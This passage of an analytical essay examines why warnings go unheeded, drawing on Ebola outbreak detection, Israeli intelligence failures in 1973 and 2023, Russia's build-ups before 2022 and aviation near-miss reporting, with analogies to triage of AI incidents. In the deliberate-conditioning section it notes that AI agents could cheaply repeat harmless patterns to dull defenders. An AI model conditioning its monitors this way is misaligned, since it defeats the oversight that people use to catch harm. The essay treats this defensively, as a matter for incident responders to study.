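On 18 March, WHO still presumed that some of the early patients had Lassa fever (Matson, Chertow and Munster, 2020, *Delayed recognition of Ebola virus disease*). Three days later, Guinea's health ministry reported 49 patients, 59% of whom had died. The Pasteur Institute in Lyon found Ebola in samples from 15 of the 20 people it tested (Dixon and Schafer, 2014, *Ebola Viral Disease Outbreak*).

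Matson and his co-authors say that a hospital in Guéckédou confirmed cholera in seven patients, who probably also had Ebola. The test correctly detected the bacteria, but with cholera to explain the illness, doctors had no obvious reason to look for a second infection.

Malaria and other fevers also made Ebola harder to notice. *Transmission dynamics and control of Ebola virus disease (EVD)* explains that Ebola's early symptoms are nonspecific and some patients have only a fever, so doctors can easily mistake it for malaria. *The etiology of Ebola virus disease-like illnesses in Ebola virusnegative patients* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2016) shows how hard it is to tell the diseases apart even when doctors are looking for Ebola. Of 278 patients in Sierra Leone whom doctors admitted as suspected Ebola cases during the epidemic but who tested negative, about 44% had malaria and 13% had Lassa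 fever. Only 4% of the 278 had any bleeding, the symptom most people associate with Ebola.

Guinea's doctors also had little reason to expect Ebola. Bausch and Schwarz (2014) point out in *Outbreak of Ebola Virus Disease in Guinea* that nobody had seen the virus in the country before, and every earlier outbreak had started at least 2,400 km farther east. Unfamiliarity might have delayed the diagnosis even in a region without cholera. But five unexplained sudden deaths would have given district officials a stronger reason to call in a specialist laboratory than five apparent cases of cholera did.

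### The Lassa laboratory at Kenema

Across the border, Sierra Leone already had such a laboratory because Lassa fever is endemic there. The disease causes 100,000 to 300,000 infections and about 5,000 deaths a year in the region, according to *Undiagnosed Acute Viral Febrile Illnesses, Sierra Leone* (Schoepp, Rossi and colleagues, 2014). Kenema Government Hospital had a ward for Lassa patients and a laboratory to test them, and in May 2014 that laboratory confirmed Ebola in Sierra Leone. Without the Lassa programme, the country would have had to send its samples abroad, as Guinea did.

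But by then the staff knew what to look for. Sierra Leone had stepped up its watch for imported cases on 1 April, after the bodies of two family members who had died of Ebola in Guinea were brought home for burial. Investigators later found that the country's first case was a woman who had stayed in the house of the boy in Meliandou. She had returned to Sierra Leone and died in early January, more than four months before anyone there confirmed a case. The Lassa programme supplied people and equipment that could confirm Ebola quickly once Guinea had raised the alarm, but it had not provided the first warning.

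Its routine work was much narrower. *Emerging trends in Lassa fever* (Branco, Grove and colleagues, 2011) describes tests for the Lassa virus and for antibodies against it in patients admitted to the ward over the previous five years. *Serosurveillance of viral pathogens circulating in West Africa* (O'Hearn, Voorhees and colleagues, 2016) reports that up to 70% of the samples from patients with suspected Lassa fever tested negative. These patients had some other illness, which a negative result could not identify.

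Schoepp and his co-authors, who included Kenema staff, tested stored samples that had been negative for Lassa and found signs of several other viruses, including Ebola. The samples dated from before the epidemic, so Ebola may have been infecting people in Sierra Leone while doctors in the region still thought of it as a Central African disease. The evidence is indirect because it consists of antibodies, which the body makes in response to a virus, and a test can mistake antibodies to one virus for antibodies to another. Even so, the laboratory had possible evidence of Ebola in storage and missed it because it was testing for Lassa.

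Kenema's difficulty was partly the number of samples it could not explain. Influenza laboratories have a broad test that sets aside everything except influenza, so few unexplained samples remain. Kenema's routine test only separated Lassa from all other illnesses, which left most of its samples unexplained. To follow up every one, it would have had to run a long list of further tests on patients who mostly had some other common disease.

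### Detection delays across outbreaks

Cholera and Lassa might have been an unlucky combination, but the time taken to detect Ebola hardly changed over more than 40 years of outbreaks. Matson and his co-authors compared all 17 outbreaks of the main Ebola virus, the Zaire species, that began between 1976 and 2018. For each, they estimated the time from the first infected person, whom investigators usually identified in retrospect, to the first patient whom health authorities recognised. The median was 44 days.

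That is a poor result given how much the instruments have improved. In 1976, scientists took 48 days to identify a new virus, using electron microscopes and samples that they had to send abroad. Since 1995, they have been able to identify the same virus on site within hours, using a test that copies and detects its genetic material.

The table gives some of their figures and adds two later outbreaks of related Ebola viruses. "Congo" means the Democratic Republic of the Congo.

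| Outbreak | Days from first known case to identification | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Yambuku, Congo, 1976 | 48 | 318 |
| West Africa, 2013 | 86 | about 30,000 |
| Inkanamongo, Congo, 2014 | 29 | 66 |
| Likati, Congo, 2017 | 45 | 8 |
| Bikoro, Congo, 2018 | 33 | 53 |
| Eastern Congo, 2018 | 92 | more than 3,000 |
| Uganda, 2022 | 43 | 164 |
| Eastern Congo, 2026 | 20, or 75 to 102 if it began in February | 8,728 confirmed in Congo by October |

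Among the 17 outbreaks, those with longer detection delays tended to last longer. The link between delay and the number of cases was stronger, with a rank correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean the two orderings matched exactly). This makes sense for a disease that spreads from person to person, but part of the correlation may have other causes. Armed conflict and dense populations can both delay detection and help a virus spread. Investigators may also trace large outbreaks back more carefully than small ones, and so find an earlier first case. The comparison also leaves out any outbreak that ended before anyone noticed it.

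Experience with Ebola did not reliably shorten the delay in detecting new outbreaks. In 2018, Congo was fighting the outbreak at Bikoro, in the west, while the virus spread unnoticed in the east. Health authorities recognised the eastern outbreak a week after the western one ended. The related Bundibugyo virus had appeared in eastern Congo before, but the main Ebola virus had appeared much farther west.

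Surveillance can also miss patients because of where they first seek care. *The geography of waiting* reports that 26 of 43 early patients in Uganda in 2022 first went to private clinics with poor links to the national surveillance system. Better laboratories would not have helped detect these cases until someone sent in samples.

Health workers seem to detect common diseases faster. *Timeliness of the outbreak surveillance and response process* compares outbreaks of many diseases across WHO's African region and reports detection within three days for cholera, five for Lassa fever and 18 for Marburg, a relative of Ebola. The Marburg figure appears to rest on very few outbreaks, and rarity cannot be the only factor, since meningitis, which is also common, took nine days. But the comparison fits the screening experiments, in which people were much better at finding items that appeared often.

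### The outbreak of 2026

On 15 May 2026, Congo declared its 17th outbreak of Ebola disease. The previous one had ended less than six months earlier, so few countries could have been more familiar with the threat. This time the cause was Bundibugyo virus, which had caused only two known outbreaks before, in 2007 and 2012.

In *Operational epidemiology of the early phase of the 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease*, Akem and Oben (2026) use official documents to reconstruct how the outbreak was detected. The earliest patient they could document, a health worker, fell ill on 24 April. On 5 May, a social media post drew attention to unexplained deaths in the mining area of Mongbwalu, and an official alert followed on 8 May. The first tests were negative for malaria, cholera, dengue, plague and several other diseases, including Ebola caused by the Zaire species of the virus. On 14 May, the national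 laboratory in Kinshasa found another kind of Ebola virus in eight of 13 samples.

The provincial laboratory in Bunia had tested 20 samples with the standard Ebola test, and all were negative, according to WHO (2026). *The 2026 Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* explains that this test detects only the Zaire species, whereas the one used in Kinshasa covers the whole filovirus family, which includes all the Ebola viruses. The negative results could easily have ended the investigation, much as a clean scan reassured 3CX about its app. But health workers sent samples on for further analysis, a practice that had also worked for influenza in California.

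The wrong test delayed detection by days, but much more time had passed before anyone took a sample. Bos (2026), in *Congo-Brazzaville*, quotes a Red Cross report that a series of deaths had frightened people in Mongbwalu since 30 March, more than five weeks before the official alert. In August, WHO said genetic sequencing indicated that the outbreak had started in February, and that some early cases had been misdiagnosed as malaria and typhoid, according to PTI's *WHO Says Congo's Fast-Moving Ebola Outbreak Started Months Before It Was Declared* (2026). If so, the virus spread for 75 to 102 days before the laboratory detected it. The estimate of 20 days had looked like one of the fastest detections on record only because nobody had yet found the earlier cases.

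In terms of the four steps of warning, residents sensed the danger by late March, but no one with the means to investigate acted on their observations until May. Recognition took six days from the official alert, and the government declared the outbreak one day after the laboratory's finding. WHO blamed low suspicion among health workers and noted that other viruses and flu-like illnesses in the area had masked the disease. Years of Ebola outbreaks had given Congo a laboratory that could identify a rare species within days, but they had not made local clinics suspicious soon enough.

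The alarm helped other doctors at once. A Congolese man had sought care in Kampala on 11 May and died three days later, and Uganda had kept a sample from him. Technicians tested it on 15 May and found Bundibugyo virus. In October, a man with the disease passed health screening at airports in Uganda and Kenya, but doctors at a Nairobi hospital isolated him, according to CNN's *Kenya prepared for Ebola, it still slipped through*. Kenya had spent months training health workers for such a case. Practice and equipment are much more useful once someone has identified the threat, but a first warning has to come before that.

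### When the likely answer is wrong

Common illness helped detection where health workers had a rule for handling samples they could not explain, but it hid the new disease where a familiar diagnosis, or a negative result on a narrow test, ended the investigation. Nuzzo (2026), in *Known pathogen, unprepared system*, argues that health authorities should stop preparing for one pathogen at a time and instead use tests that cover families of viruses and expand regional capacity to sequence genes. Tests for Bundibugyo already existed in 2026, but the system for using them did not work well enough to prevent the delay.

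A comparable rule for AI would send an incident to a specialist team if investigators could tell that an agent was responsible but could not identify the model, who was running it or what it was trying to do. The team could handle this only if such cases were uncommon, and at present they might not be. Few of the publicly reported incidents in Manifold's collection include the exact model and version, so an outsider would have to count most of them as unexplained, as most samples were at Kenema. AI companies know more about their own incidents than they publish, and sharing that information would probably reduce the number of unexplained cases considerably.

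Even a good rule for unexplained cases would have missed the seven patients at Guéckédou, because their doctors had an explanation and a laboratory result to support it. Investigators can guard against this by reopening some closed cases at random. Suppose a coordinated campaign produces 50 incidents, analysts close each one as ordinary fraud, and a second team reopens 2% of all closed cases. The chance that the team reopens at least one of the 50 is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. For a campaign of 200 incidents, it is about 98%. Reopening a case helps only if the second team looks for something the first did not, since another cholera test at Guéckédou would have confirmed the cholera.

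## Repeated false alarms before surprise attacks

An army planning a surprise attack can choose how its preparations look and repeat them until its opponent takes them for routine. Unlike Ebola's resemblance to malaria, some false alarms in military intelligence are therefore deliberate, and the enemy benefits when defenders stop responding to them.

### Israel's false alarm in the spring of 1973

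Israel's regular army was small in 1973, so the country's defence depended on reservists, who took a day or more to call up. It relied on its Directorate of Military Intelligence, headed by Major General Eli Zeira, to warn of an attack. In April and May, Egypt moved forces towards the Suez Canal, which separated its army from the Israelis in Sinai, and Israel received reports that Egypt and Syria would soon attack. Zeira judged war unlikely. The chief of staff, David Elazar, disagreed and ordered an alert that lasted until August. The army formed new units early and moved equipment closer to the fronts. Historians usually put the cost at about $10 million. No attack came, and Zeira appeared to have been right.

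Egypt went on calling up reservists and sending them home, about twenty times that year by Egyptian accounts. It announced a large exercise on the canal for 1 to 7 October. On the Golan Heights, Syria had increased its tanks in forward positions from 250 to about 850 in six months, and its anti-aircraft missile batteries from two in May to 31. Aryeh Shalev, who ran Zeira's research department, told Prime Minister Golda Meir that the Egyptian build-up was an exercise. He reminded her that Military Intelligence had been right in May, and again called the risk of war low. Egypt and Syria attacked on 6 October, hours after a warning from an Egyptian source had persuaded Israel to mobilise.

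Avi Shlaim, in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates* (1976), asked why Israel misread its enemies' intentions despite ample, accurate information about their movements. Part of his answer was the cry-wolf effect: after several alarms without a war, the same movements no longer looked like preparations for one. Michael Handel, in *The Yom Kippur War and the Inevitability of Surprise* (1977), added that people question an intelligence agency less as its record improves. On this account, the spring alert weakened later warnings both by making alarms look expensive and by adding a success to the leading sceptic's record.

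The cry-wolf explanation fits Zeira's superiors better than Zeira. He had thought war unlikely before the spring alert, so the alert's outcome cannot have caused that belief. He and his analysts held a theory, later known as "the Concept", that Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft or missiles able to strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Elazar had overruled Zeira in the spring. In October, Elazar mostly deferred to Zeira until the last day, as one would expect if the earlier alarm had made Elazar less confident in his own judgment.

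### Bar-Joseph's objection

Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli political scientist, puts much more weight on the errors of particular officers, above all Zeira. His main evidence concerns secret listening devices in Egypt, which Israelis called the "special means". Israel Hayom's *The 'ears of the country' weren't listening* reports that only Zeira could order their use. From June 1973, Military Intelligence avoided discovery by switching them on only for a few hours every few weeks, to check that they worked. *The secret mechanism that left the IDF asleep on Oct. 7* (Ilnai, 2026) reports that Yoel Porat, the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit, later testified that he had pressed Zeira to activate them before the war, without success. The Agranat Commission, the official inquiry into the war, criticised Zeira for this and said that intelligence sources lose all value if they go unused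 for fear of losing them.

Zeira may also have misled his superiors. In *The Voice is Dayan's Voice*, Raz examines whether Zeira deliberately let Elazar and the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, believe that the devices were working. If they thought the devices were on and had picked up nothing, that alone would explain their calm. Whatever had happened in May, they would have had what seemed like fresh evidence that Egypt was not preparing for war. Bar-Joseph admits that Zeira's reasons are "a mystery which is not likely to be fully solved" (quoted in The Wilson Quarterly, 2014).

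Records of what officials said and wrote in early October could help decide between the two explanations. Shalev used the spring alert as an argument, which supports Shlaim and Handel. But officers who had lived through the same false alarms did not all reach the same conclusion. Binyamin Siman-Tov, a junior intelligence officer in Israel's Southern Command, wrote two reports in the first days of October arguing that the Egyptian exercise might be cover for a real crossing of the canal, but his superior did not pass them on. The earlier alarms therefore did not make the signs unreadable, and a different officer in the right post might have read them correctly.

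Raz also considers how likely the devices were to have picked up a warning in time, which is the hardest question and can no longer be tested. If they would have recorded orders for war, Zeira's decision alone could have lost Israel the warning, even if its leaders had not remembered the false alarm in May. If Egypt kept such orders off the lines until the last hours, the devices would have mattered less and the interpretation of visible troop movements more. From what is known, the false alarm helps explain why Israel's leaders accepted a mistaken assessment, while the Concept and Zeira's conduct better explain why they received one. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Revisionist View of the Intelligence Failure of the Yom Kippur War* (2022) notes that Israelis still argue over whether to blame the intelligence officers or the politicians.

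A second agency might have corrected the error, but American intelligence, which also judged war unlikely, relied mainly on the Israeli assessment and so was not an independent check. A hundred companies that all use the same triage software would not be independent checks on one another either.

### The night before 7 October 2023

On October 7, 2023, thousands of fighters led by Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, broke through the border fence into southern Israel. They killed nearly 1,200 people and took 251 hostages. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) and the Shin Bet, Israel's domestic security agency, have both published inquiries into what they knew beforehand.

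The most important sign came from Israeli SIM cards. The Shin Bet had run a long and expensive operation to get them into the hands of the Nukhba, Hamas's elite force, so that their activation might warn of an attack. At nine in the evening on 6 October, dozens of SIM cards in Gaza came on. According to Ynetnews' *Hamas used emoji code ahead of Oct. 7 attack, report reveals*, intelligence officials discussed this until 11.30 and noted that it happened every few weeks. When reports of other movements within Hamas followed, Military Intelligence suggested that the group feared an Israeli assassination after a leak from a cabinet meeting. Officials attributed further signs to routine checks. Later, they detected irregular activity among Hamas's rocket forces.

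The IDF's investigators counted at least five warning signs the night before Hamas attacked Israel. Ynetnews' *There were 5 warning signs the night before the Hamas invasion* reports that officers found a plausible explanation for each, mainly that similar things had happened in earlier weeks, months and years. At 3.03 a.m. the Shin Bet told other security bodies that the signs could point to offensive activity. But according to the agency's own inquiry, reported in Michigan Public's *What went wrong?* (2025), its agents discounted Hamas's activation of SIM cards because the group had activated a similar number at the same time the year before.

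Accounts differ on how closely the SIM card activations before the 7 October attack matched those in earlier incidents. The Shin Bet counted 45 cards, which came on gradually from the evening of 5 October. Israel Hayom's *The errors made by the IDF didn't begin on October 7* (2024) says that Hamas activated far more cards than before, over a wider area. The Jerusalem Post reports that the IDF and the Shin Bet denied a report of 1,000 cards coming on at once and said that dozens had also come on in earlier incidents. If Israel Hayom is right, officers could have seen that the activations were unusual by comparing them with earlier ones, but did not do so. Officers could not have learned anything from the number of cards if the Shin Bet's account is correct.

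The earlier activations may not have been harmless. Zitun, in *Military intelligence thought it 'knew everything'*, reports the IDF's finding that Hamas had planned to invade during the Jewish High Holidays of 2022 and again at Passover in 2023, but postponed both attacks. JNS's *IDF: Hamas used emojis as code for launching Oct. 7 assault* cites an Israeli television report that Hamas had used the same emoji code, an instruction to switch to Israeli SIM cards, in September 2022 and April 2023. The activation a year earlier that reassured the Shin Bet was therefore probably part of a real attack that Hamas called off. Because analysts had recorded it as a normal event, they learned to ignore the warning.

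In the winter of 1939 to 1940, Hans Oster, a German officer who opposed Hitler, repeatedly told the Dutch military attaché in Berlin the planned date of Germany's attack in the west. Hitler kept postponing the attack, and the Dutch command stopped trusting the attaché, although his information had been good each time.

### How much the earlier activations explain

The response on the night of 6 October was small. Commanders asked for two surveillance drones, raised the readiness of some air defences and recalled some officers from leave, but not the battalion commanders. They never declared even the lowest level of intelligence alert. According to The Jerusalem Post, the head of Southern Command, Yaron Finkelman, and his intelligence chief thought Hamas might be holding a drill or preparing a minor attack or an infiltration by dozens of fighters at most. Finkelman had concluded in a July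 2022 meeting that Hamas could surprise Israel only if it disguised its preparations as a drill, or if Israel thought Hamas was making them because it feared an Israeli attack. Zitun, citing another journalist, reports that Finkelman made both mistakes on the night of 6 October.

The history of SIM activations clearly made the attack harder to recognize, but at least two other causes did as much damage. Israel's military did not believe that Hamas wanted a large war or could launch one. The Times of Israel's *Before Oct. 7, IDF probe shows, Hamas duped Israel* reports that the army considered a wide surprise attack from Gaza unrealistic and expected early warning if one came. Israel had obtained versions of Hamas's invasion plan in 2018 and 2022, but the Shin Bet had not treated it as a realistic threat. Southern Command's worst case was about 70 attackers from two places. According to Fox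 News, the IDF maintains that even if it had changed its assessment that night, it would have raised the alert only for a local attack.

Events at the border suggest that this belief mattered more than fatigue. Hamas had organised violent riots at the fence on Fridays during the summer, but Friday 6 October was unusually quiet. One duty officer told investigators he had nothing to write in his daily report, and the calm made commanders feel safer. The SIM activations also reassured them, because these were frequent and familiar. People tired of noise should notice when it stops, so the commanders' reaction to both signs is easier to explain if they were already convinced that no war was coming.

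Officers also limited the response to protect the SIM cards as a source. Ilnai, relying on anonymous officers and unpublished inquiry material, reports that a senior officer told the air force at 3.30 a.m. to avoid conspicuous activity, and that the official he spoke to went back to sleep until the sirens sounded. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, had meanwhile written "Do not think this is nothing" at the top of a page. He listed a landing from the sea and an infiltration through a known tunnel, and asked for ground forces at both places, but subordinates did not send them. Halevi took the threat seriously but was looking for the wrong event, much as players of the luggage-screening game could search carefully and still overlook the rarest items.

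Even analysts who recognized every warning sign would have had little intelligence to examine. Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence service, had stopped monitoring Hamas's lower-ranking operatives well before the war. The one drone that routinely flew over Gaza did not switch on its camera that night until four in the morning, and nobody saw the thousands of men gathering to cross the border.

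These findings come partly from the army's investigations of itself. A later committee of experts rated five of the army's inquiries as failing, including the one into the night before the attack, and found that investigators often lacked expertise, Ynetnews reports. The committee also concluded that proper analysis of that night's intelligence could have produced a clear warning, according to i24NEWS's *IDF review panel*. Hindsight makes that conclusion easier to reach, but it cannot have shaped the Shin Bet's reassuring summary, which was written that night and called the SIM activity "not unusual" because of similar tests the year before.

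### Russia's two build-ups

In March and April 2021, Russia gathered roughly 100,000 troops near Ukraine and in occupied Crimea. The US military's European Command raised its watch level to "potential imminent crisis". On 22 April the Russian defence minister said the exercises had achieved their aims and ordered the troops home. Much of their heavy equipment stayed near the border.

A second build-up began that autumn. From about November, American and British officials told their allies that Russia was preparing a large invasion, and over the following weeks they published an unusual amount of intelligence to support the claim. France and Germany doubted it, and Ukraine's leaders publicly played down the danger for months. On 15 February 2022 Russia announced that some units were returning to base after exercises, much as it had the previous April. It invaded nine days later. Bruno Kahl,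 the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, was in Kyiv that morning and had to leave by road.

Some Ukrainian officials cited the first Russian build-up as a reason to doubt the second. In January 2022 the defence minister, Oleksii Reznikov, said that Russian troop numbers were comparable to those of spring 2021, and President Volodymyr Zelensky said he saw no greater escalation than before. They may have believed the danger was greater than they admitted, since Zelensky later told *The Washington Post* that open warnings would have cost the country billions of dollars a month and set off a panic. Their public comparison with 2021 still shows how an earlier false alarm can make a real threat sound ordinary.

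French intelligence doubted an invasion for a different reason. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, told *Le Monde* that his analysts had thought conquering Ukraine would be too costly and that Russia had other options. They were judging what a sensible Russian leader would do, much as Israel believed in 1973 that Egypt would not start a war it could not win. Other Europeans remembered the false American claims about Iraqi weapons in 2003. That was also a false alarm, but it had damaged their trust in American intelligence rather than their reading of troop movements.

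The first build-up gave analysts something to compare with the second. Independent researchers using satellite images and social media videos could see which units had come from farther away, and that equipment from the spring was still in place. By January 2022, there were also troops from Russia's far east in Belarus and reports of blood supplies near the border. But American agencies also appear to have had intelligence about Russia's plans, which probably contributed more to their confidence than any comparison with the spring, so their success is only modest evidence that a baseline helps.

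The invasion of Ukraine is stronger evidence against the idea that false alarms inevitably make people less alert. The American military raised its alert level at the end of March 2021, and the Russian troops then went home. Less than a year later, American agencies correctly warned of the invasion. Those who doubted the warning had seen the same false alarm, so something else must explain the disagreement, probably differences in what each side could learn about Russian plans and what it already believed about Russian aims.

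### Deliberate conditioning

An attacker can try to make the defender disbelieve warnings by repeatedly making visible preparations, such as a mobilisation or an exercise near the border, and then standing down. The defender's first few responses prove expensive and unnecessary, so it eventually stops responding, and the attacker turns the next exercise into an attack. Egypt's deception plan in 1973 relied partly on this. President Anwar Sadat claimed in his memoirs that the spring scare had also been a deception, but according to other accounts, Egypt considered attacking in May and put it off. Sadat had an obvious interest in making the delay look planned.

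The method also works on people who watch instruments. In February 1942, two German battleships and a cruiser escaped from Brest through the English Channel in daylight. In the preceding weeks, the Germans had gradually increased their jamming of British coastal radar. Each day's change was too small to alarm the operators, who blamed the worsening interference on the weather.

The mathematics explains why the method is effective, and also where a defender goes wrong. Suppose that a defender starts with no opinion about how often a mobilisation leads to an attack. By a rule due to the eighteenth-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, after n mobilisations without an attack, the chance that the next will lead to one is

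P(attack) = 1 ÷ (n + 2).

After twenty harmless mobilisations, this gives 1 in 22, or about 4.5%. An alert can still be worth ordering at that probability. If it costs $10 million and would prevent the damage, it is worthwhile whenever being caught unprepared would cost more than 22 times as much, or $220 million. A war that killed more than 2,500 Israeli soldiers did far more damage than that. But a government that ordered alerts on this basis would have paid for twenty useless ones before the one that mattered, and each would have given its critics another argument.

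The rule's larger error is to assume that every mobilisation has the same chance of turning into an attack. A patient attacker controls the sequence and will produce twenty harmless mobilisations first, just as a country that is only training its army would. The twenty cases therefore provide almost no evidence about which of the two the defender faces, and their repetition gives the defender little reason to grow calmer.

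A better way to distinguish an attack from a rehearsal is to look for steps that a rehearsal does not need. In the two days before the 1973 war, the Soviet Union flew its advisers' families out of Egypt and Syria, which made little sense for an exercise. Russia's blood supplies near Ukraine before the 2022 invasion were a similar sign. But such steps tend to come late, and an attacker can delay them further by telling its own side as little as possible. Before the attack of 7 October 2023, Hamas briefed dozens of operatives at first, hundreds by Friday evening and thousands only overnight.

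It is less clear whether Hamas conditioned Israel deliberately. On 12 September 2023 it posted a video of its fighters blasting through a replica of the border gate and storming a mock Israeli town, according to The Times of Israel's *Hamas led Israel to believe it planned attacks in West Bank*. A source told Reuters, for *'Our 9/11'*, that Israel had seen such training and mistaken it for posturing. The training may have been a calculated display, or Hamas may simply have needed to practise. If the SIM activations belonged to postponed attacks, they conditioned Israel without anyone having planned it. Defenders therefore cannot rule out conditioning by showing that an opponent lacks the patience to plan it. AI agents could also repeat a harmless pattern with far fewer resources than an army needs.

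### Warnings that nobody investigates

Governments appoint commissions to investigate disasters, but not cases where an army goes on alert, the enemy notices and the attack never comes. Handel called this problem a self-negating prophecy. A warning leads to a mobilisation, the mobilisation persuades the enemy to wait, and afterwards nobody can tell whether the warning was correct. Elazar's alert in the spring of 1973 may have been an example. If Egypt postponed an attack partly because Israel looked ready, the alert succeeded, even though everyone remembered it as an expensive false alarm.

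Betts, in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), argues that intelligence failures are inevitable because evidence is ambiguous and reforms decay. He attributes the major ones mainly to the psychology of leaders, and less to analysts missing relevant data. If he is right, a disaster does not prove that there was a fault better organisation would have removed. A study of disasters alone also cannot show how often leaders with the same weaknesses acted on similar warnings.

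The following invented figures show how misleading a list of failures can be. They cover 25 real plans for attack.

| Earlier false alarms | Defenders ready | Defenders surprised | Share surprised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many | 16 | 4 | 20% |
| Few | 3 | 2 | 40% |

Suppose defenders who have had many false alarms face 20 attacks and are surprised by four, while other defenders face five attacks and are surprised by two. A historian who studies only the six surprises will find that many false alarms preceded four of them, and may well conclude that false alarms cause surprise. Yet the defenders with many false alarms were surprised half as often as the others. If the attackers had called off ten of the 16 attacks for which these defenders were ready, the records would also count those ten successes as false alarms.

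Real cases probably have a further bias, because investigators who count a correct warning with the wrong date as an error make the warning system seem less accurate than it was. *Warning Intelligence*, a monograph by the long-serving American analyst Grabo, lists "Timing and the Cry-Wolf Syndrome" as a single hazard. That makes sense, because an analyst who correctly foresees an attack but gets the date wrong will at first appear to have raised a false alarm. Oster's warnings to the Dutch, for example, looked false for months.

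Because of this bias, surprise attacks are much weaker evidence than they seem for the dulling view's claim that frequent false alarms usually make defenders worse. The Israeli cases of 1973 and 2023 were chosen because they ended badly, and Russia's invasion is famous partly because the warning was right, so these cases can't provide a fair count of successes and failures. The Israeli cases are better evidence for the mechanism, because in both, people with the decisive signs in front of them gave earlier harmless episodes as a reason not to worry. Shalev cited the false alarm of May 1973 before the attack that October, and the Shin Bet cited the previous year's SIM activations hours before Hamas's attack in 2023.

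## Aviation near misses, recorded and ignored

Unlike armies, which seldom study attacks that never came, aviation routinely studies near misses. Pilots, controllers and other aviation workers in the United States file about 100,000 reports a year of mistakes, hazards and narrow escapes. If frequent minor incidents improve warning anywhere, they should do so in aviation. Yet several government databases already held records of near misses in the airspace near Washington where an airliner and an army helicopter collided in January 2025.

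### How a report becomes an alert

On 1 December 1974, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too early on the way to Dulles Airport in Virginia and hit a mountaintop, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake at the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United told its own pilots but had no system for telling pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

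The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control, responded by creating the Aviation Safety Reporting System. It asked NASA to operate the system because pilots would hesitate to report their own mistakes to the agency that could punish them. Reports began to arrive in April 1976.

Anyone may send a report. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) spares people who unintentionally break a rule a fine or a suspended licence if they report it within ten days and have had no violation in the previous five years. The FAA may still record the violation. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or cases that reveal incompetence, and controllers have a separate scheme.

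Under the process described in NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts screen each report within five working days. The staff are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, and they may telephone the reporter to clarify a point. They then return the strip of the form that carries the reporter's name and keep no copy. If a report reveals a hazard, they send an alert bulletin or a less urgent notice to whoever can fix it, and they discuss some of these with the FAA in a monthly call. Removing names encourages people to be candid, but it prevents anyone from asking the reporter further questions later. According to *ASRS Database Online*, NASA does not verify the reports.

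In February 2026 NASA received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, but an expert has looked at the rest too. A security operations centre that gets tens of thousands of alerts a day cannot have an expert look at each one. Much of the difference arises because people write aviation reports only about events they think are worth reporting.

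### Whether reporting made flying safer

NASA credits the reports with helping to shape several major changes, including crew resource management, which trains crews to share work and speak up about errors, and the 1981 sterile cockpit rule, which bans unnecessary activity in the cockpit during critical stages of flight. Smaller fixes are easier to trace. After a notice in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge a painted X so that pilots would not mistake a piece of pavement for a taxiway. After another notice, the FAA agreed to correct a discrepancy between two of its charts.

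Nobody has measured how many lives this saved. Aircraft, training and regulation all changed over the same 50 years, and some of those changes drew on the reports, so the effects are very hard to separate. NASA calls the number of accidents prevented "unknowable". Counting reports does not help much. In the FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026), an official credits a strong reporting culture for a 14% fall in pilots' reports of lasers pointed at them, but the number would also have fallen if pilots had grown tired of reporting.

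The best evidence therefore comes from specific reports that led to specific repairs, and from the TWA accident, where another airline already had the warning that TWA lacked. These cases are good evidence that reporting removes hazards, but they don't show how many accidents it has prevented.

### Fifteen thousand close encounters

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an army Black Hawk helicopter flying south along the Potomac River struck a regional jet that was about to land at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The helicopter was on Route 4, which the FAA had charted beneath the approach to runway 33. Helicopters were supposed to stay at or below 200 feet there, but even a helicopter at 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet beneath a landing airliner. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

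The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates air accidents, found that close encounters had been common. Between October 2021 and December 2024, helicopters and commercial aircraft near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times, FlightGlobal reports. In 85 of those cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet vertically. The airport handled 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in that period, according to AVweb's *NTSB Issues ‘Urgent’ Call to Prohibit DCA Helo Traffic*, so there was one close encounter for every 62 take-offs and landings.

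Many of the 15,214 were probably legal and uneventful, because controllers routinely allowed helicopter pilots to keep clear of airliners by eye. The 85, about two a month, are harder to excuse.

In *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* (2026), NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy gave Congress the final report's full analysis, which shows that the evidence was scattered across several records.

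| Record | What it held | Who had it | Use before the collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated risk detection | The 15,214 close encounters | FAA | Reviewers judged selected cases one at a time |
| Radar tracks | 348 encounters within 500 feet, January 2018 to February 2025 | FAA | Nobody used them to count close encounters |
| Orders to climb or descend from airliners' collision-avoidance systems | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles of the airport | A data-sharing programme of the FAA and the industry | Nobody actively monitored the data from ground receivers |
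| Airline pilots' reports | 85 close calls with helicopters, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines and the same programme | Airlines reviewed their own |
| Army pilots' hazard reports | No near collisions | Army | There was nothing to read |

The 85 pilot reports and the 85 very close encounters are separate counts that happen to match.

### Why nobody moved the route

The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to most of this data. Its risk-detection software produced 874 reports on the area between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classed none of them as a near mid-air collision, although pilots and controllers reported several close calls in those years. The reviewers mostly looked for broken rules, so they would find little wrong with a dangerous encounter in which everyone had followed the rules. The FAA also had no standard measure of when two aircraft were too close. Its rules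 required an annual review of the helicopter routes, but it could not produce a record of one for Washington.

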